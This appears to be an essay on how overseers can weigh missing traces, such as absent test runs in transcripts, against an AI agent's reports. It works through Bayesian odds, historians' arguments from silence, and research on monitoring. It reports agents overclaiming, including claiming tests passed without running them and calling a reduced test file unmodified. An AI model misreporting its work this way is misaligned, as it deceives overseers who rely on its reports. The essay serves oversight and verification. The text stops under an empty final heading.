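# When missing corroboration should count as evidence against an AI agent's claims

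## What an agent reports and what its work leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by operating software over many steps and then reports on its work. Companies use agents to repair programs, answer customers, book travel and read large collections of documents. The agent's overseer, the person responsible for its work, often sees only the report, which can be false. For instance, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts runs in which a coding agent claims that the tests pass without having run any.

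An overseer can check an agent's report by looking for other signs of the work. Work usually leaves some, such as a changed file, a log entry, or a new database row. Anything an action leaves behind, apart from the report, is a trace, and a searchable collection of traces is a record. If the overseer searches a record and finds nothing, the agent may not have done the work. But the agent may have done it and left the trace in a different record, or someone may have deleted the record. The overseer therefore needs to know when an empty search is a reason to disbelieve the agent.

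Corroboration is a trace that is more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Many traces fail that condition. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents, and the program that read one agent's transcripts marked a certain file as read at every step, including 36 steps in which no such file existed. The mark appeared whatever the agent did, so it could not support a claim that the agent had read the file. Silence is the result of searching a record for a trace and not finding it, so an overseer who has not searched does not yet know whether there is silence.

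### How an agent works, and who keeps the records

A language model by itself only produces text. According to Anthropic's guide *How tool use works*, a model acts by writing a structured request, or tool call, that names an operation and its inputs, such as a command to run or a file to change. Other software carries out the operation and sends back the result, which the model reads before making another request or writing its answer. Anthropic points out that a model can describe sending an email but needs a tool to send it. The model can write "I have sent the email" just as easily whether or not it made a tool call first.

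The harness is the software that runs this cycle around the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a configured system made up of a model, a harness, the environment they act in, and the user or institution that gives them authority. This division helps because the parts produce different records. Zhu and Cai call an agent's success verifiable when someone can check it by "evidence outside the model's own narrative", which in practice means evidence from the harness or the environment.

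The most important of these records is the transcript, which the harness writes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's messages and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, anything that passes through a tool is saved to a transcript on disk, including file contents and command output, according to the documentation page *claude directory*. If the model writes "the tests pass now" halfway through a session, the harness records that sentence alongside the tool results, and a careless reader may mistake it for one. But the sentence is an earlier claim by the same agent, so it corroborates very little.

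The final report is the model's last message to the person who set the task. It usually compresses hours of activity into a few paragraphs and contains several separate claims. Nothing in the basic cycle checks that message against the tool calls before it.

Many agents can also delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second instance of a model with its own conversation. Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK* gives the example of a subagent that only runs tests and analyses the results. Its tool calls stay in its own conversation, and the harness stores its transcript in a separate file. Only its final message goes back to the main agent. The main agent may summarise that message again for the user, so a report that the tests passed may have gone through two summaries.

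A monitor is a person, program or model that examines an agent's work and reports on it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes one that OpenAI built for its staff's coding agents. After each session ends, a model reviews the agent's tool use and internal reasoning and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. The claims in a monitor's report need support just as the agent's do.

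### "I ran the full test suite and all 212 tests passed"

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing software. The agent edits two files and reports, "I ran the full test suite and all 212 tests passed." A test is a short program that checks whether part of the software works correctly, and the suite is the project's full set of tests. The manager who reads the report has to decide whether to release the repaired version to customers that evening.

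The message contains three claims: that the agent ran the suite, that it ran all of it, and that every test passed. An agent might have run all 212 tests and seen nine fail, or run only six tests, all of which passed, and described them as the suite.

If the project uses pytest, a program for running Python tests, each claim would leave its own trace. For the claim that the agent ran the suite, the trace is a tool call in the transcript that starts pytest, together with its output. That trace alone does not establish much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which examines the records of coding agents, counts an agent as having run tests if it called any of several test programs or merely ran its own script to check something. It counts runs of the project's own suite separately.

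Checking the word "full" requires a count of the tests. According to its documentation, pytest prints how many tests it has collected at the start of a run and counts the passes, failures and skips in its last line. pytest's *Working with custom markers* gives an example of a run restricted to certain tests. It ends with "1 passed, 3 deselected", which means that every test that ran passed but most of the suite did not run. The manager should therefore look for 212 collected tests with none deselected, and should also know from another source that the project has 212 tests.

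That last condition matters because the suite itself can change. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a case in which one Claude model took over a job from another company's model and inherited a test file that had shrunk from 15 checks to 4. In its closing note, the Claude model called the file unmodified, reported that the full suite passed, and quoted a result of one test passed in 0.02 seconds. Checking whether the suite was complete would have required the older version of the file, because the run's output could not show whether checks were missing.

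An agent's claim that every test passed can be checked against the closing line of the test output and the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. pytest's *Exit codes* lists 0 for a run in which all the collected tests passed, 1 for a run with failures, and 5 when pytest collected no tests. However, a 0 does not always mean that tests ran. pytest can rerun only the tests that failed last time, and *How to re-run failed tests and maintain state between test runs* describes a setting under which pytest runs nothing and still exits successfully if it knows of no earlier failures. A manager who checked only the exit code could accept a run of zero tests, though the printed output would show that none ran.

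A test run can also leave records outside the transcript. By default, pytest keeps a small cache in the project folder that lists the tests it has found and the ones that failed last time. It can also write a separate results file with an entry for each test. Because pytest writes these records itself, they don't depend on the harness having captured the session. They may still be missing after a test run if someone disabled or cleared the cache and didn't request the results file.

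### Four kinds of claim

"I ran the suite" is a claim about an action, which leaves traces in records of activity, above all the transcript. "The billing fault is gone" is a claim about the resulting state, so it should be checked in the software itself. Anthropic uses the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, whatever the transcript contains. A confirmation page isn't enough either, since it can appear on the screen when no order exists.

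Whether an agent took an action and whether the intended outcome occurred are separate questions. An agent may have submitted the booking form, only for the airline's system to drop the request. More awkwardly, the outcome can be fine even though the agent never did what it described. Suppose the agent in the billing example ran no tests, but its repair was good. The manager runs the suite that evening and all 212 tests pass. The software does pass its tests, but the agent's claim to have run them is still false.

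*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to define an overclaim as a final response that reports work which the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. The definition applies whether or not the agent meant to mislead, and whether or not the delivered work is any good. If the manager only cares about working software, a fresh test run may well be enough for that evening's decision, whatever the agent did earlier. But the agent's earlier conduct still matters for claims the manager cannot check so easily, because an agent that invented a test run may have invented other things in the same report.

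Claims of finding nothing, such as "I read all 40 contracts and found no unusual clauses," are harder to corroborate. An absent clause leaves no trace, but the overseer can look for traces of the search. These show whether the agent was in a position to find anything, though not whether it read carefully. Smyth and colleagues, who gave agents sets of files to review, count a file as touched only if a tool returned to the agent at least one line that occurs in no other file. A file name in a list or a command that mentions the file is not enough.

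The remaining kind of claim is one that an agent passes on from another agent. If a subagent ran the tests, the main agent's claim that "all 212 tests passed" is based on a message from the subagent. That message, which is in the main transcript, is fairly good evidence that the subagent reported a pass, but checking whether the tests ran requires the subagent's own transcript. Smyth and colleagues therefore merged the subagents' records with the main transcript before measuring what each agent had read. Otherwise, an agent that had properly delegated its whole review would have looked as if it had opened nothing.

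A single report can mix all these kinds, sometimes within a sentence, so an overseer has to split it up before looking for anything.

### Four things that "there is no evidence for it" can mean

The manager asks a colleague to look into the agent's test run, and the colleague replies, "There is no evidence that it ran the tests." That answer could describe four different situations.

The record may contradict the claim, as when the transcript contains a pytest run whose last line reads "203 passed, 9 failed". *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, counts a builder's report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. In one such report, the builder said its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

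In other cases, a record that would hold the trace doesn't contain it. The harness captured every tool call, the transcript is intact and covers the subagents, and the colleague has searched it for every command that could start the tests and found none. This counts heavily against the agent's claim that it ran them. When the transcript really is complete, the absence of a command is almost the same as a contradiction, which is why Smyth and colleagues can speak of a transcript that shows the agent did *not* do something.

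The trace may also be missing because the colleague searched a record that would not contain it. Perhaps they searched the main transcript, but a subagent ran the tests and its tool calls are in another file. Or there may be no transcript to search, since Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and Anthropic documents a setting that stops it from writing them at all. A record can also have less obvious gaps. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that helps a reviewer trace an agent's claim back to the actions, files and checks behind it. The system gathers events through hooks, small programs that run at set moments of a session, and also keeps a copy of the whole transcript because the hooks may miss some kinds of tool use. A colleague who searched only the log of hook events could find no test run even though one took place. In all these cases the trace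 would be missing whether or not the agent told the truth, so its absence gives the manager no reason to change their mind.

Finally, perhaps nobody looked for evidence. The colleague may have read the agent's report, seen no output attached, and said "There is no evidence" without checking anything else. In that case, the statement has no bearing on the tests.

A contradiction or an unopened record is fairly easy to deal with once someone has recognised it, because the manager can reject the claim as it stands or open the record. The two silences are harder because they look identical on the screen. A search for the word "pytest" returns zero results both from a complete transcript and from one that never included the subagent. To tell them apart, the manager needs to know how the record was made: which program wrote it, which activity that program could capture, whether it was running at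 the time, and how long anyone kept the result. Kim and colleagues' system marks where rows of the transcript are missing or in an unfamiliar form, and it logs its own operation, so that a reviewer who finds a hole can distinguish a mistake by the agent from a mistake by the tracing software. Most overseers have no such notes and have to work out for themselves what the record would have contained if the agent had run all 212 tests.

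## How much a missing trace tells: the probability

How much the colleague's empty search should change the manager's mind depends on two probabilities. The capture probability, d, is the probability that the colleague finds the trace if the agent ran the tests. The stray probability, f, is the probability that the colleague finds the same trace if the agent did not run them, for instance because an earlier session left its test output in the same folder. Both depend on the search as well as the record. A hurried search of a complete transcript may have a lower capture probability than a careful search of one with gaps.

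### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If 20% of reports like this one are false, the odds that the agent's claim is false are 20 to 80, or 0.25. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) write the theorem as the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, equal the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

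An empty search can go into this formula like any other observation. If the agent's claim is false, the colleague finds nothing with probability 1 − f. If the claim is true, the colleague finds nothing with probability 1 − d. So:

odds of falsity after the search = odds of falsity before it × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio of silence. Silence counts against the claim when this ratio is above 1 and changes nothing when it equals 1. Young and colleagues illustrate a ratio of 1 with Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which supposedly orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Astronomers would find no teapot whether or not it existed, so their failure to find one is no evidence against it. People who doubt the teapot exists do so because it was improbable to begin with.

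### If a find would help the claim, an empty search must hurt it

Suppose that finding a pytest command in the transcript would support the agent's claim. Then the colleague must be more likely to find one if the claim is true than if it is false, so d is greater than f. That makes 1 − f greater than 1 − d, so the likelihood ratio of silence is above 1. A manager who would have accepted the command as support must therefore accept its absence as at least slight evidence against the claim.

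Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the term "risk principle" for the claim that any experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could also disconfirm it. An overseer violates this principle by treating a log as relevant when it supports the agent's claim but irrelevant when it doesn't.

The principle conflicts with the popular slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the slogan is false under three assumptions: the searcher is not already certain of the hypothesis, the evidence they are looking for is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and they take into account everything else they know. Under these assumptions, someone who checks the snow around a cabin and finds no bear tracks has some evidence that no bear has visited.

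Stephens shows why the last assumption matters by imagining sharing the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. The snow would then be smooth whether or not a bear had come, so smooth snow wouldn't be evidence either way. An overseer is in the same position if a cleanup script deletes all test output at the end of each session. Someone who didn't know about the script would wrongly take the empty folder as evidence against the agent.

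Stephens also points out that the argument gives only the direction of the change, not its size. The fall could be as small as from 80% to 79.9%. The argument also doesn't settle what to believe overall, since other evidence may point the other way.

### From negligible to decisive

Suppose the company's agents have made 1,000 reports like this one, 800 of them true. Suppose also that the transcripts cover all tool calls, including those of subagents, and that the colleague knows every command that could start the tests, so that d is 0.98 and f is 0.01. The colleague's search would then find nothing for 16 of the 800 true reports and 198 of the 200 false ones. Since 198 of these 214 empty searches belong to false reports, the claim is about 92.5% likely to be false. The formula gives the same answer, because the likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, raises the odds of falsity from 0.25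 to about 12.4.

Now suppose the agents hand most of their test runs to subagents, and the colleague has only the main transcripts. The capture probability falls to 0.30, so the search finds nothing for 560 true reports and 198 false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4, and a report for which the search finds nothing is only about 26% likely to be false.

The table gives the results for several capture probabilities, with the other figures unchanged. In every row, the search also finds nothing for 198 of the 200 false reports.

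| Capture probability (d) | Empty searches among 800 true reports | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 4 | 198 | 98% |
| 0.98 | 16 | 49.5 | 92.5% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 9.9 | 71% |
| 0.50 | 400 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 0.30 | 560 | 1.4 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 792 | 1.0 | 20% |

With these figures, a missing trace makes the claim more likely false than true only if d is above about 0.75. If 95% of the agents' reports were true, d would have to be above about 0.95. So the more reliable the agents are, the better the record has to be before a missing trace makes their claim probably false.

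The stray probability f has little effect on how strongly an empty search counts against the claim. If f rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the likelihood ratio in the first example falls only from 49.5 to 45. But f matters a great deal when the colleague finds the trace, because the ratio in favour of the claim is then d/f, which the same rise reduces from 98 to 9.8. So an overseer whose search came up empty should focus on estimating d, while one who has found a trace should worry about f, especially if the agent could have forged the trace.

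If the record is good, with d at 0.98, the colleague finds the trace for 784 true reports and 2 false ones out of the same 1,000. Finding the trace raises the probability that the claim is true from 80% to 99.7%, and an empty search lowers it to 7.5%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each result occurs, is the original 80%. Searching a good record therefore usually raises the manager's confidence in the agent a little, and sometimes lowers it a lot.

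### What the starting probability includes

The 80% is the share of true reports among reports that make this claim, not the share of sessions in which agents run the tests, so it already takes into account that the agent made the claim. Suppose agents run the full suite in half of all sessions. Those that run it say so 96% of the time, and those that don't still claim they did 24% of the time. An agent is then four times as likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false, and hearing it raises the manager's probability that the suite was run from 50% to 80%.

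A manager who starts out 80% confident that the claim is true, then adds confidence because "the agent told me it ran them", counts the message twice. That would raise the figure to 94%. After an empty search of the complete transcript, the manager would then think the claim was only about 76% likely to be false, when the correct figure is 92.5%.

The starting figure should come from checked reports by similar agents on similar tasks. Measurements of overclaims, such as those by Smyth and colleagues, are one possible source.

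### Sober's fossils

In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober examined what determines how much an absence of evidence tells us, using gaps in the fossil record as the main example. Sober takes two simpler cases from Douglas Walton, who studied everyday arguments. A person sitting under a tin roof who hears no rain can reasonably conclude that it isn't raining. It would be absurd for the same person to conclude that Jupiter is calm because they hear no storm there.

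Stephens reports Walton's explanation that the argument needs a further premise: if the claim were true, I would have evidence of it. This premise holds for the rain but not for Jupiter. Most records fall in between. If a transcript covers 90% of test runs, the manager would probably, but not certainly, have evidence of a real run. Stephens notes that when evidence is a matter of probability, neither Walton's premise nor its opposite is true.

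Sober therefore attaches probabilities to a chain that runs from a source to a trace to an observation. In the fossil case, the hypothesis is that two living species have a common ancestor. If they do, and if evolution is gradual, animals intermediate between the two must once have lived. Some of them may have left fossils, and an expedition may find one. Sober assumes that once an intermediate has lived, the chance of finding its fossil is the same whether or not the two species share an ancestor. Philosophers say the intermediate "screens off" the hypothesis from the observation. Given this assumption, since the fossil supports the existence of the intermediate and the intermediate supports common ancestry, the fossil supports common ancestry too. Without such an assumption, evidence for one link need not be evidence for the next.

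In the model, a is the probability that someone finds a fossil intermediate if intermediates existed, and q is the probability that intermediates existed if the two species had separate ancestors. Common ancestry guarantees intermediates, so the probability of a find is a under common ancestry and qa under separate ancestry. Finding an intermediate favours common ancestry by a ratio of a/(qa) = 1/q. Failing to find one favours separate ancestry by (1 − qa)/(1 − a), which is the likelihood ratio of silence again, with a in place of d and qa in place of f.

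Suppose that q is 0.1 and that, if an intermediate existed, an expedition would have only a 1% chance of finding a fossil of it. Finding one would favour common ancestry by a ratio of 10, enough to change a biologist's mind. If the expedition found nothing, that would favour separate ancestry by a ratio of only about 1.009, which would make almost no difference.

A find has a ratio of d/f, and a silence has a ratio of (1 − f)/(1 − d). If d is greater than f, the first ratio is larger exactly when d + f is less than 1. Fossils form rarely and expeditions find few of them, so d and f are both small, and a find is much stronger evidence than a gap. Sober concludes that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, but often so weak that people treat it as no evidence.

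An agent's records can be much better than fossil beds. In the test-suite example with the complete transcript, d + f is 0.99, so a find is stronger evidence than a silence, with a ratio of 98 compared with 49.5. If d rose to 0.995, the sum would exceed 1 and a silence would be the stronger evidence, with a ratio of 198 compared with 99.5 for a find.

But the capture probability depends on every step needed to find a trace. For the test run, the harness has to write the entry, the entry has to survive until the search, and the colleague has to recognise it. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.99, 0.995 and 0.995, d is their product, 0.98. If someone had deleted half of the transcripts before the search, d would be 0.49, and the likelihood ratio of silence would fall from 49.5 to about 1.9.

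### Never looking, and looking with the wrong net

If nobody looks for a fossil, a is zero and the formula gives a ratio of 1. Stephens gets the same result for a person who never looks at the snow, since they would see no tracks whether or not a bear had come. Strevens likewise excludes an expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields. A colleague who reports "no evidence" after reading only the agent's message hasn't looked for a trace either, so the report is not evidence against the agent's claim.

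Even a thorough search can be uninformative if the method fixes the result. In an example Sober borrows from the physicist Arthur Eddington, someone fishes in a lake with a net whose holes let through any fish that isn't more than ten inches long. Every fish in the net is longer than that. This does not favour the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are that long over the hypothesis that only half of them are, because the net would contain only long fish under either hypothesis.

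If a logging program captures only file edits, its log will show no test runs whether or not the agent ran any. A colleague who finds 40 edits and no test runs therefore can't tell from the log, however carefully they read it, whether the agent spent the whole session editing.

Sober also points out that people who fail to find what they are looking for usually find something else, and that they should reason from what they did find. In the manager's weaker example, the capture probability of 0.30 was an average over sessions with a subagent and sessions without one. The call that starts a subagent appears in the main transcript, so the colleague can see which kind of session this was. If the agent started no subagent, d is back at 0.98 and the claim is about 92.5% likely to be false. If it did start one, a test command would seldom appear in the main transcript anyway, so the manager's estimate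 should stay close to the original 20%. This assumes that agents making false claims use subagents as often as the others. A colleague who writes only "no test run found" leaves out whether the agent started a subagent, which the manager needs to know to choose between the two estimates.

### Can reviewers agree on the capture probability?

Strevens accepts Sober's mathematics but doubts that scientists can apply it to missing fossils. His doubt rests on a distinction between objective and subjective evidence. He calls evidence objective to the extent that investigators agree on its likelihood ratio.

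Everyone agrees that an expedition will not find the fossil of an intermediate animal that never lived. It is harder to estimate the probability that the expedition will miss the fossil of an animal that did live. That probability depends on the animal's habitat, habits and predators, on how its remains could have fossilized, and on whether those fossils ended up where the expedition dug. To get a single number, a scientist has to average over these possibilities, weighting each by how plausible it seems. Scientists will weight them differently, so they may agree that a failed search counts against the animal's existence and still disagree about whether it almost rules the animal out or only means that they should keep digging.

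The same thing can happen with an agent's transcript. Suppose two reviewers don't know whether the file they searched includes the subagents' tool calls. If it does, d is 0.98. If it doesn't, d is 0.01, because a test command would turn up only by accident. The first reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the file includes the calls, and the second thinks there is a 20% chance. Weighting the two values of d by these chances gives capture probabilities of about 0.88 for the first reviewer and 0.20 for the second. After an empty search, the first should think the agent's claim is 68% likely to be false, and the second should think it is 24% likely.

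If they had found the test command, they would have barely disagreed, since both would think the claim at least about 99% likely to be true. Strevens describes a similar asymmetry. If only a real intermediate could have left a certain fossil, everyone will regard finding it as overwhelming evidence that the intermediate existed, however likely they thought the expedition was to find it.

Strevens suggests this is what statisticians mean by the slogan, but concedes that the resulting doctrine may go too far. If it is applied strictly, a fruitless search is never scientific evidence that something doesn't exist, unless the searchers covered every place it could be.

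The objection seems weaker for agents than for fossils, because the two reviewers have ways to settle their disagreement. They can find out how the harness stores subagent transcripts, or start 50 test runs and count how many the search recovers. Until they do, their estimates of d are guesses, and Strevens is right that a precise-looking 68% would depend heavily on which reviewer calculated it.

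In *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry*, Nunley also objects to Sober's way of comparing finds with gaps. Nunley accepts common ancestry but considers the general account of evidential strength flawed and seemingly inconsistent. The comparison depends on using the likelihood ratio to measure strength, and Stephens notes that Bayesians disagree about the best measure. The manager doesn't need to settle that dispute, because Bayes' theorem gives the same probability that the claim is false whichever measure is used.

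A missing trace may also be worth taking seriously for a practical reason, even when it is only weak evidence. Brewer studied how geologists reason about when plate tectonics began. They often treat missing evidence of the process as evidence that it had not yet started. Brewer argues that they are justified because doing so gives them a framework for investigating their other assumptions, such as whether the relevant rocks would have survived. A manager who searches the main transcript and finds nothing could likewise take that as a prompt to find out where the subagents' transcripts went. That is a good reason to investigate, but the claim is still only 26% likely to be false until the investigation finds something.

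### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long listed reasoning from missing evidence as a fallacy, called the "argument from ignorance". Oaksford and Hahn (2004) reject this view in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*. They argue that this kind of argument is legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak because of their content.

Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, compare two examples. One is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." The other is that a drug is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed. The drug argument can be good if the trials would probably have revealed any toxicity. The ghost argument is very weak because people doubt that any test could detect ghosts and find ghosts improbable to begin with. Hahn and Oaksford use the language of medical tests, calling the capture probability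 d the test's sensitivity and 1 − f its selectivity. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, they find that a positive result is a stronger argument than a negative one when selectivity exceeds sensitivity, provided the two add up to more than 1. Selectivity exceeds sensitivity when d + f is less than 1, which is Sober's condition again.

*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. It examined what it calls epistemic closure, which corresponds to a record's coverage, the degree to which the record would contain a trace of every event of the relevant kind. In its example, the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming." If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this is hardly a reason to expect Smith. It is a better reason if everyone else has replied, and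 if the organiser has heard from everybody, including Smith, then Smith is coming.

In one experiment, 72 undergraduates judged arguments based on four sources: a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. There were four versions of the argument for each source, and each participant saw one of them. Two versions relied on a statement in the source, for example that a secret treaty did or did not exist. The other two relied on the absence of a statement. In one, the newspapers hadn't reported a treaty, so there was none. In the other, they hadn't denied a treaty, so there was one, which has the same form as the ghost argument.

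Participants always found an argument from a missing statement weaker than the source's statement that the thing existed. But the differences between the versions of the argument varied significantly from source to source. Arguments with the form of the ghost example averaged about 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. For the library catalogue they averaged 6.2, compared with 4.0 for the more ordinary inference that a book was not on the shelf, since the catalogue didn't list it as there. So the same form of argument could be weak with one source and fairly convincing with another, as the probabilistic account predicts.

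The result is encouraging because it shows that people treat silence differently depending on the source. But Hahn and colleagues did not compare the ratings with measurements of how complete each source was, so the experiment cannot show that people give silence the right weight. A manager who feels sure that a transcript would have contained the missing evidence could still be badly wrong.

### Several missing traces

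Overseers often look for several traces, some of which would support the agent's claim and some of which would undermine it. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove that failing to find a good argument for a claim can count against it if the claim is more probable when more good arguments for it exist, and if a person is more likely to find one when there are more to find. They add that someone who counts the missing arguments for a claim usually has to count the missing arguments against it as well.

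Suppose the company's harness adds a warning to 90% of sessions that end without a test run, and mistakenly to 1% of the others. The colleague, who has only the main transcript, finds neither a test command nor a warning. The missing command multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 1.4, so a manager who asked only about the command would put the probability at 26%. The missing warning multiplies the odds by a further 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1, which lowers the probability to about 3%.

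That calculation multiplies the two ratios, which is valid only if the two absences are independent among true claims and also among false claims. Within each group, not finding one trace must not make the colleague less likely to find the other. Records of the same session often fail this condition because one fault can affect several of them.

Suppose two logs each record 95% of real test runs and almost never record a run that didn't happen. Each log misses 5% of real runs, so a missing entry in one log is about 20 times as likely if the run didn't happen as if it did (1/0.05). If the logs fail independently, both miss the same real run 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and the ratio when both entries are missing is about 400. If the claim that the run happened had an 80% probability of being true before the logs were checked, it now has a 99% probability of being false.

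Now suppose that both logs are on the same server, and that server outages cause 4 of each log's 5 percentage points of misses. Both logs miss a run 4% of the time because of outages, and about 0.01% of the time because they fail separately at the same moment. The ratio for finding no record in either log is therefore 1/0.0401, or about 25, which makes the claim about 86% likely to be false, compared with 83% if only the first log is checked and has no record.

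The correct method is to take the silences one at a time. The first log's silence multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 20. The effect of the second depends on how likely that log is to miss a real run that the first log has already missed. Because the logs share a server, that probability is about 80%, so the second silence multiplies the odds by only 1/0.80, or 1.25. Even a hundred silent logs on the same server could not multiply the odds by more than 25 in total, because all of them miss the run in the 4% of cases when the server is down.

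Causes other than an outage can also remove several traces at once. If a subagent ran the tests in a temporary copy of the project and the harness then deleted that copy, pytest's cache and its results file would both disappear. A flawed search can also miss several traces. If the agent started the tests through a script with another name, a colleague who searches three logs for the word "pytest" will find nothing in any of them. The manager should not count these results as three pieces of evidence, because they all come from the same mistake.

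Missing records that are each weak evidence can be strong evidence together if the records fail independently. Ten such records, each with a ratio of 1.4, would have a combined ratio of about 30. If a second log switches on whenever the first one fails, both will almost never miss the same real run, so silence in both is stronger evidence than the product of their separate ratios suggests. To tell these cases apart, the manager has to know what could have stopped several records at once.

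## When a record's silence counts: historians, lawyers and philosophers

Historians often have to judge whether a source would have mentioned an event if it had happened, usually with much worse records than an agent's transcript. They call reasoning from a missing mention the argument from silence. Their rules for it are in effect rules for deciding when the capture probability is high, although most of these historians wrote before anyone described the rules in those terms. Lawyers have a similar rule for missing entries in business records, and philosophers have one for things a person fails to see or hear about.

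### What historians ask of a silent source

In their *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos examine the everyday argument that if something were true, we would have heard of it. This would hold in general only if someone had observed and recorded every event and every document had survived, but most events go unrecorded and most documents have been lost. They therefore trust the argument less for periods that have lost more documents. They also reject the excuse that the lost documents probably contained nothing interesting, because chance determines which manuscripts survive.

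They warn in particular against concluding that peasants had nothing to complain about because the documents of some period contain no complaints from them. Governments often kept such complaints out of the record, so the documents would look the same if the peasants had been miserable.

Langlois and Seignobos accept the argument from silence in two situations. In one, an author set out to list every fact of a certain kind and knew them all. The *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register of offices, covered all the provinces of the empire, so a province missing from it did not exist at the time. In the other, the author could not have overlooked the fact. If the Franks had held regular assemblies of the people, Gregory of Tours could not have described the life of their kings without mentioning them.

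A transcript of every tool call is like the Roman register, while an agent's final report is selective, like Gregory's history. If the report on the billing repair leaves out which folder the agent opened first, the manager learns nothing about the folder, but if it leaves out testing entirely, the manager has some reason to think that the agent ran no tests.

Gilbert Garraghan's *A Guide to Historical Method* (1946), which Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024) quotes at length, reduces the rules to two conditions: the writer would certainly have known about the alleged fact if it were true, and would certainly have mentioned it. When both hold, Garraghan considers it morally certain, meaning certain enough to act on, that the alleged fact is false.

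Garraghan supports the second condition by arguing that a writer would have mentioned the fact if leaving it out would have damaged their reputation, hurt their family or party, or helped their enemies. This argument doesn't apply to a logging program, which has no such motives and records whatever its settings cover.

Both conditions can fail in surprising ways. A historian can't assume, for instance, that a well-placed person knew about an important event. Garraghan cites Augustine of Hippo, one of the most learned churchmen of the age. In about 405, Augustine knew nothing of the Synod of Sardica, a major church council held some sixty years earlier, even though he knew of writings that mention it often.

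Magna Carta is a hard case for the other condition. The historian Krishnaji Chitnis notes that later historians praised the charter as a great national document, while writers of the time recorded nothing about its greatness because they saw it as a feudal document of little significance, much like several others. Someone who asks whether a chronicler could have passed over something so important is judging importance by what happened afterwards. A reviewer can make the same mistake with a log. The test run may matter most to a manager who is about to release the software, but the engineer who set up the log months earlier may have cared only about which files changed.

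Historians also ask about a source's scope. The Book of Esther mentions the Persian king by name 187 times but never mentions God. According to Briggs, in *The Argument E Silentio*, this is because the author's subject was political rather than religious: he wanted to explain the origin of a festival and encourage loyalty to the Jewish nation. The omission is therefore not evidence that he had never heard of God.

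### Can silence outweigh a witness?

An agent's report is testimony that something happened, so the manager needs to know whether silence in other records can ever be enough to reject it. The nineteenth-century writer Isaac Taylor thought that silence alone could not. In a passage reproduced in Historical Apologetics' *The argument from silence*, Taylor points out that inscriptions, coins and buildings prove important facts that no ancient writer mentions. If historians had rejected every claim that lacked support from a second writer, they would have rejected some that later discoveries confirmed.

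The Catholic Encyclopedia's article on historical criticism, hosted by New Advent, disagrees. It gives the same two conditions as Garraghan, but holds that the argument gets stronger as they become more certain. If a writer's knowledge or honesty is open to doubt, the silence of a more reliable writer can weaken or even destroy that writer's testimony. The article compares this to a trial in which one witness describes an event and another, equally well placed to see it, saw nothing.

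Taylor's examples show that ancient historians had a low capture probability for many important facts, but not that silence is weak evidence when that probability is high. The encyclopedia's position therefore fits agents better, since a complete transcript is more reliable evidence of tool calls than a summary by an agent that sometimes overclaims.

According to the same article, the silence of one work by one author can be enough if that author would have known and mentioned the fact. Even two centuries of silence may mean nothing if no author had reason to mention it. This rules out two older views about how many silent sources a historian needs. Jean Mabillon held that nobody could use an argument from silence without having every work by every author of the time, and Jean de Launoy held that an alleged fact was false if all writers had been silent about it for about two centuries. For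 the manager, one transcript that would contain the test command if the agent had run it is stronger evidence than twenty logs that record only logins and payments.

Arguments from silence still have a use. Brooks (2017), in *Arguments From Silence*, lists many innocent reasons why a text might not mention something. It may have been too familiar to need mentioning, too dangerous to mention openly, or unknown to people of the writer's social rank. The text may even mention it under a name that modern readers don't recognise. But Brooks adds that if something did not exist, silence is the only evidence its non-existence could leave. An agent that ran no tests usually leaves no entry recording that fact, so an overseer who never accepted silence as evidence could seldom catch it.

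### From proof to probability

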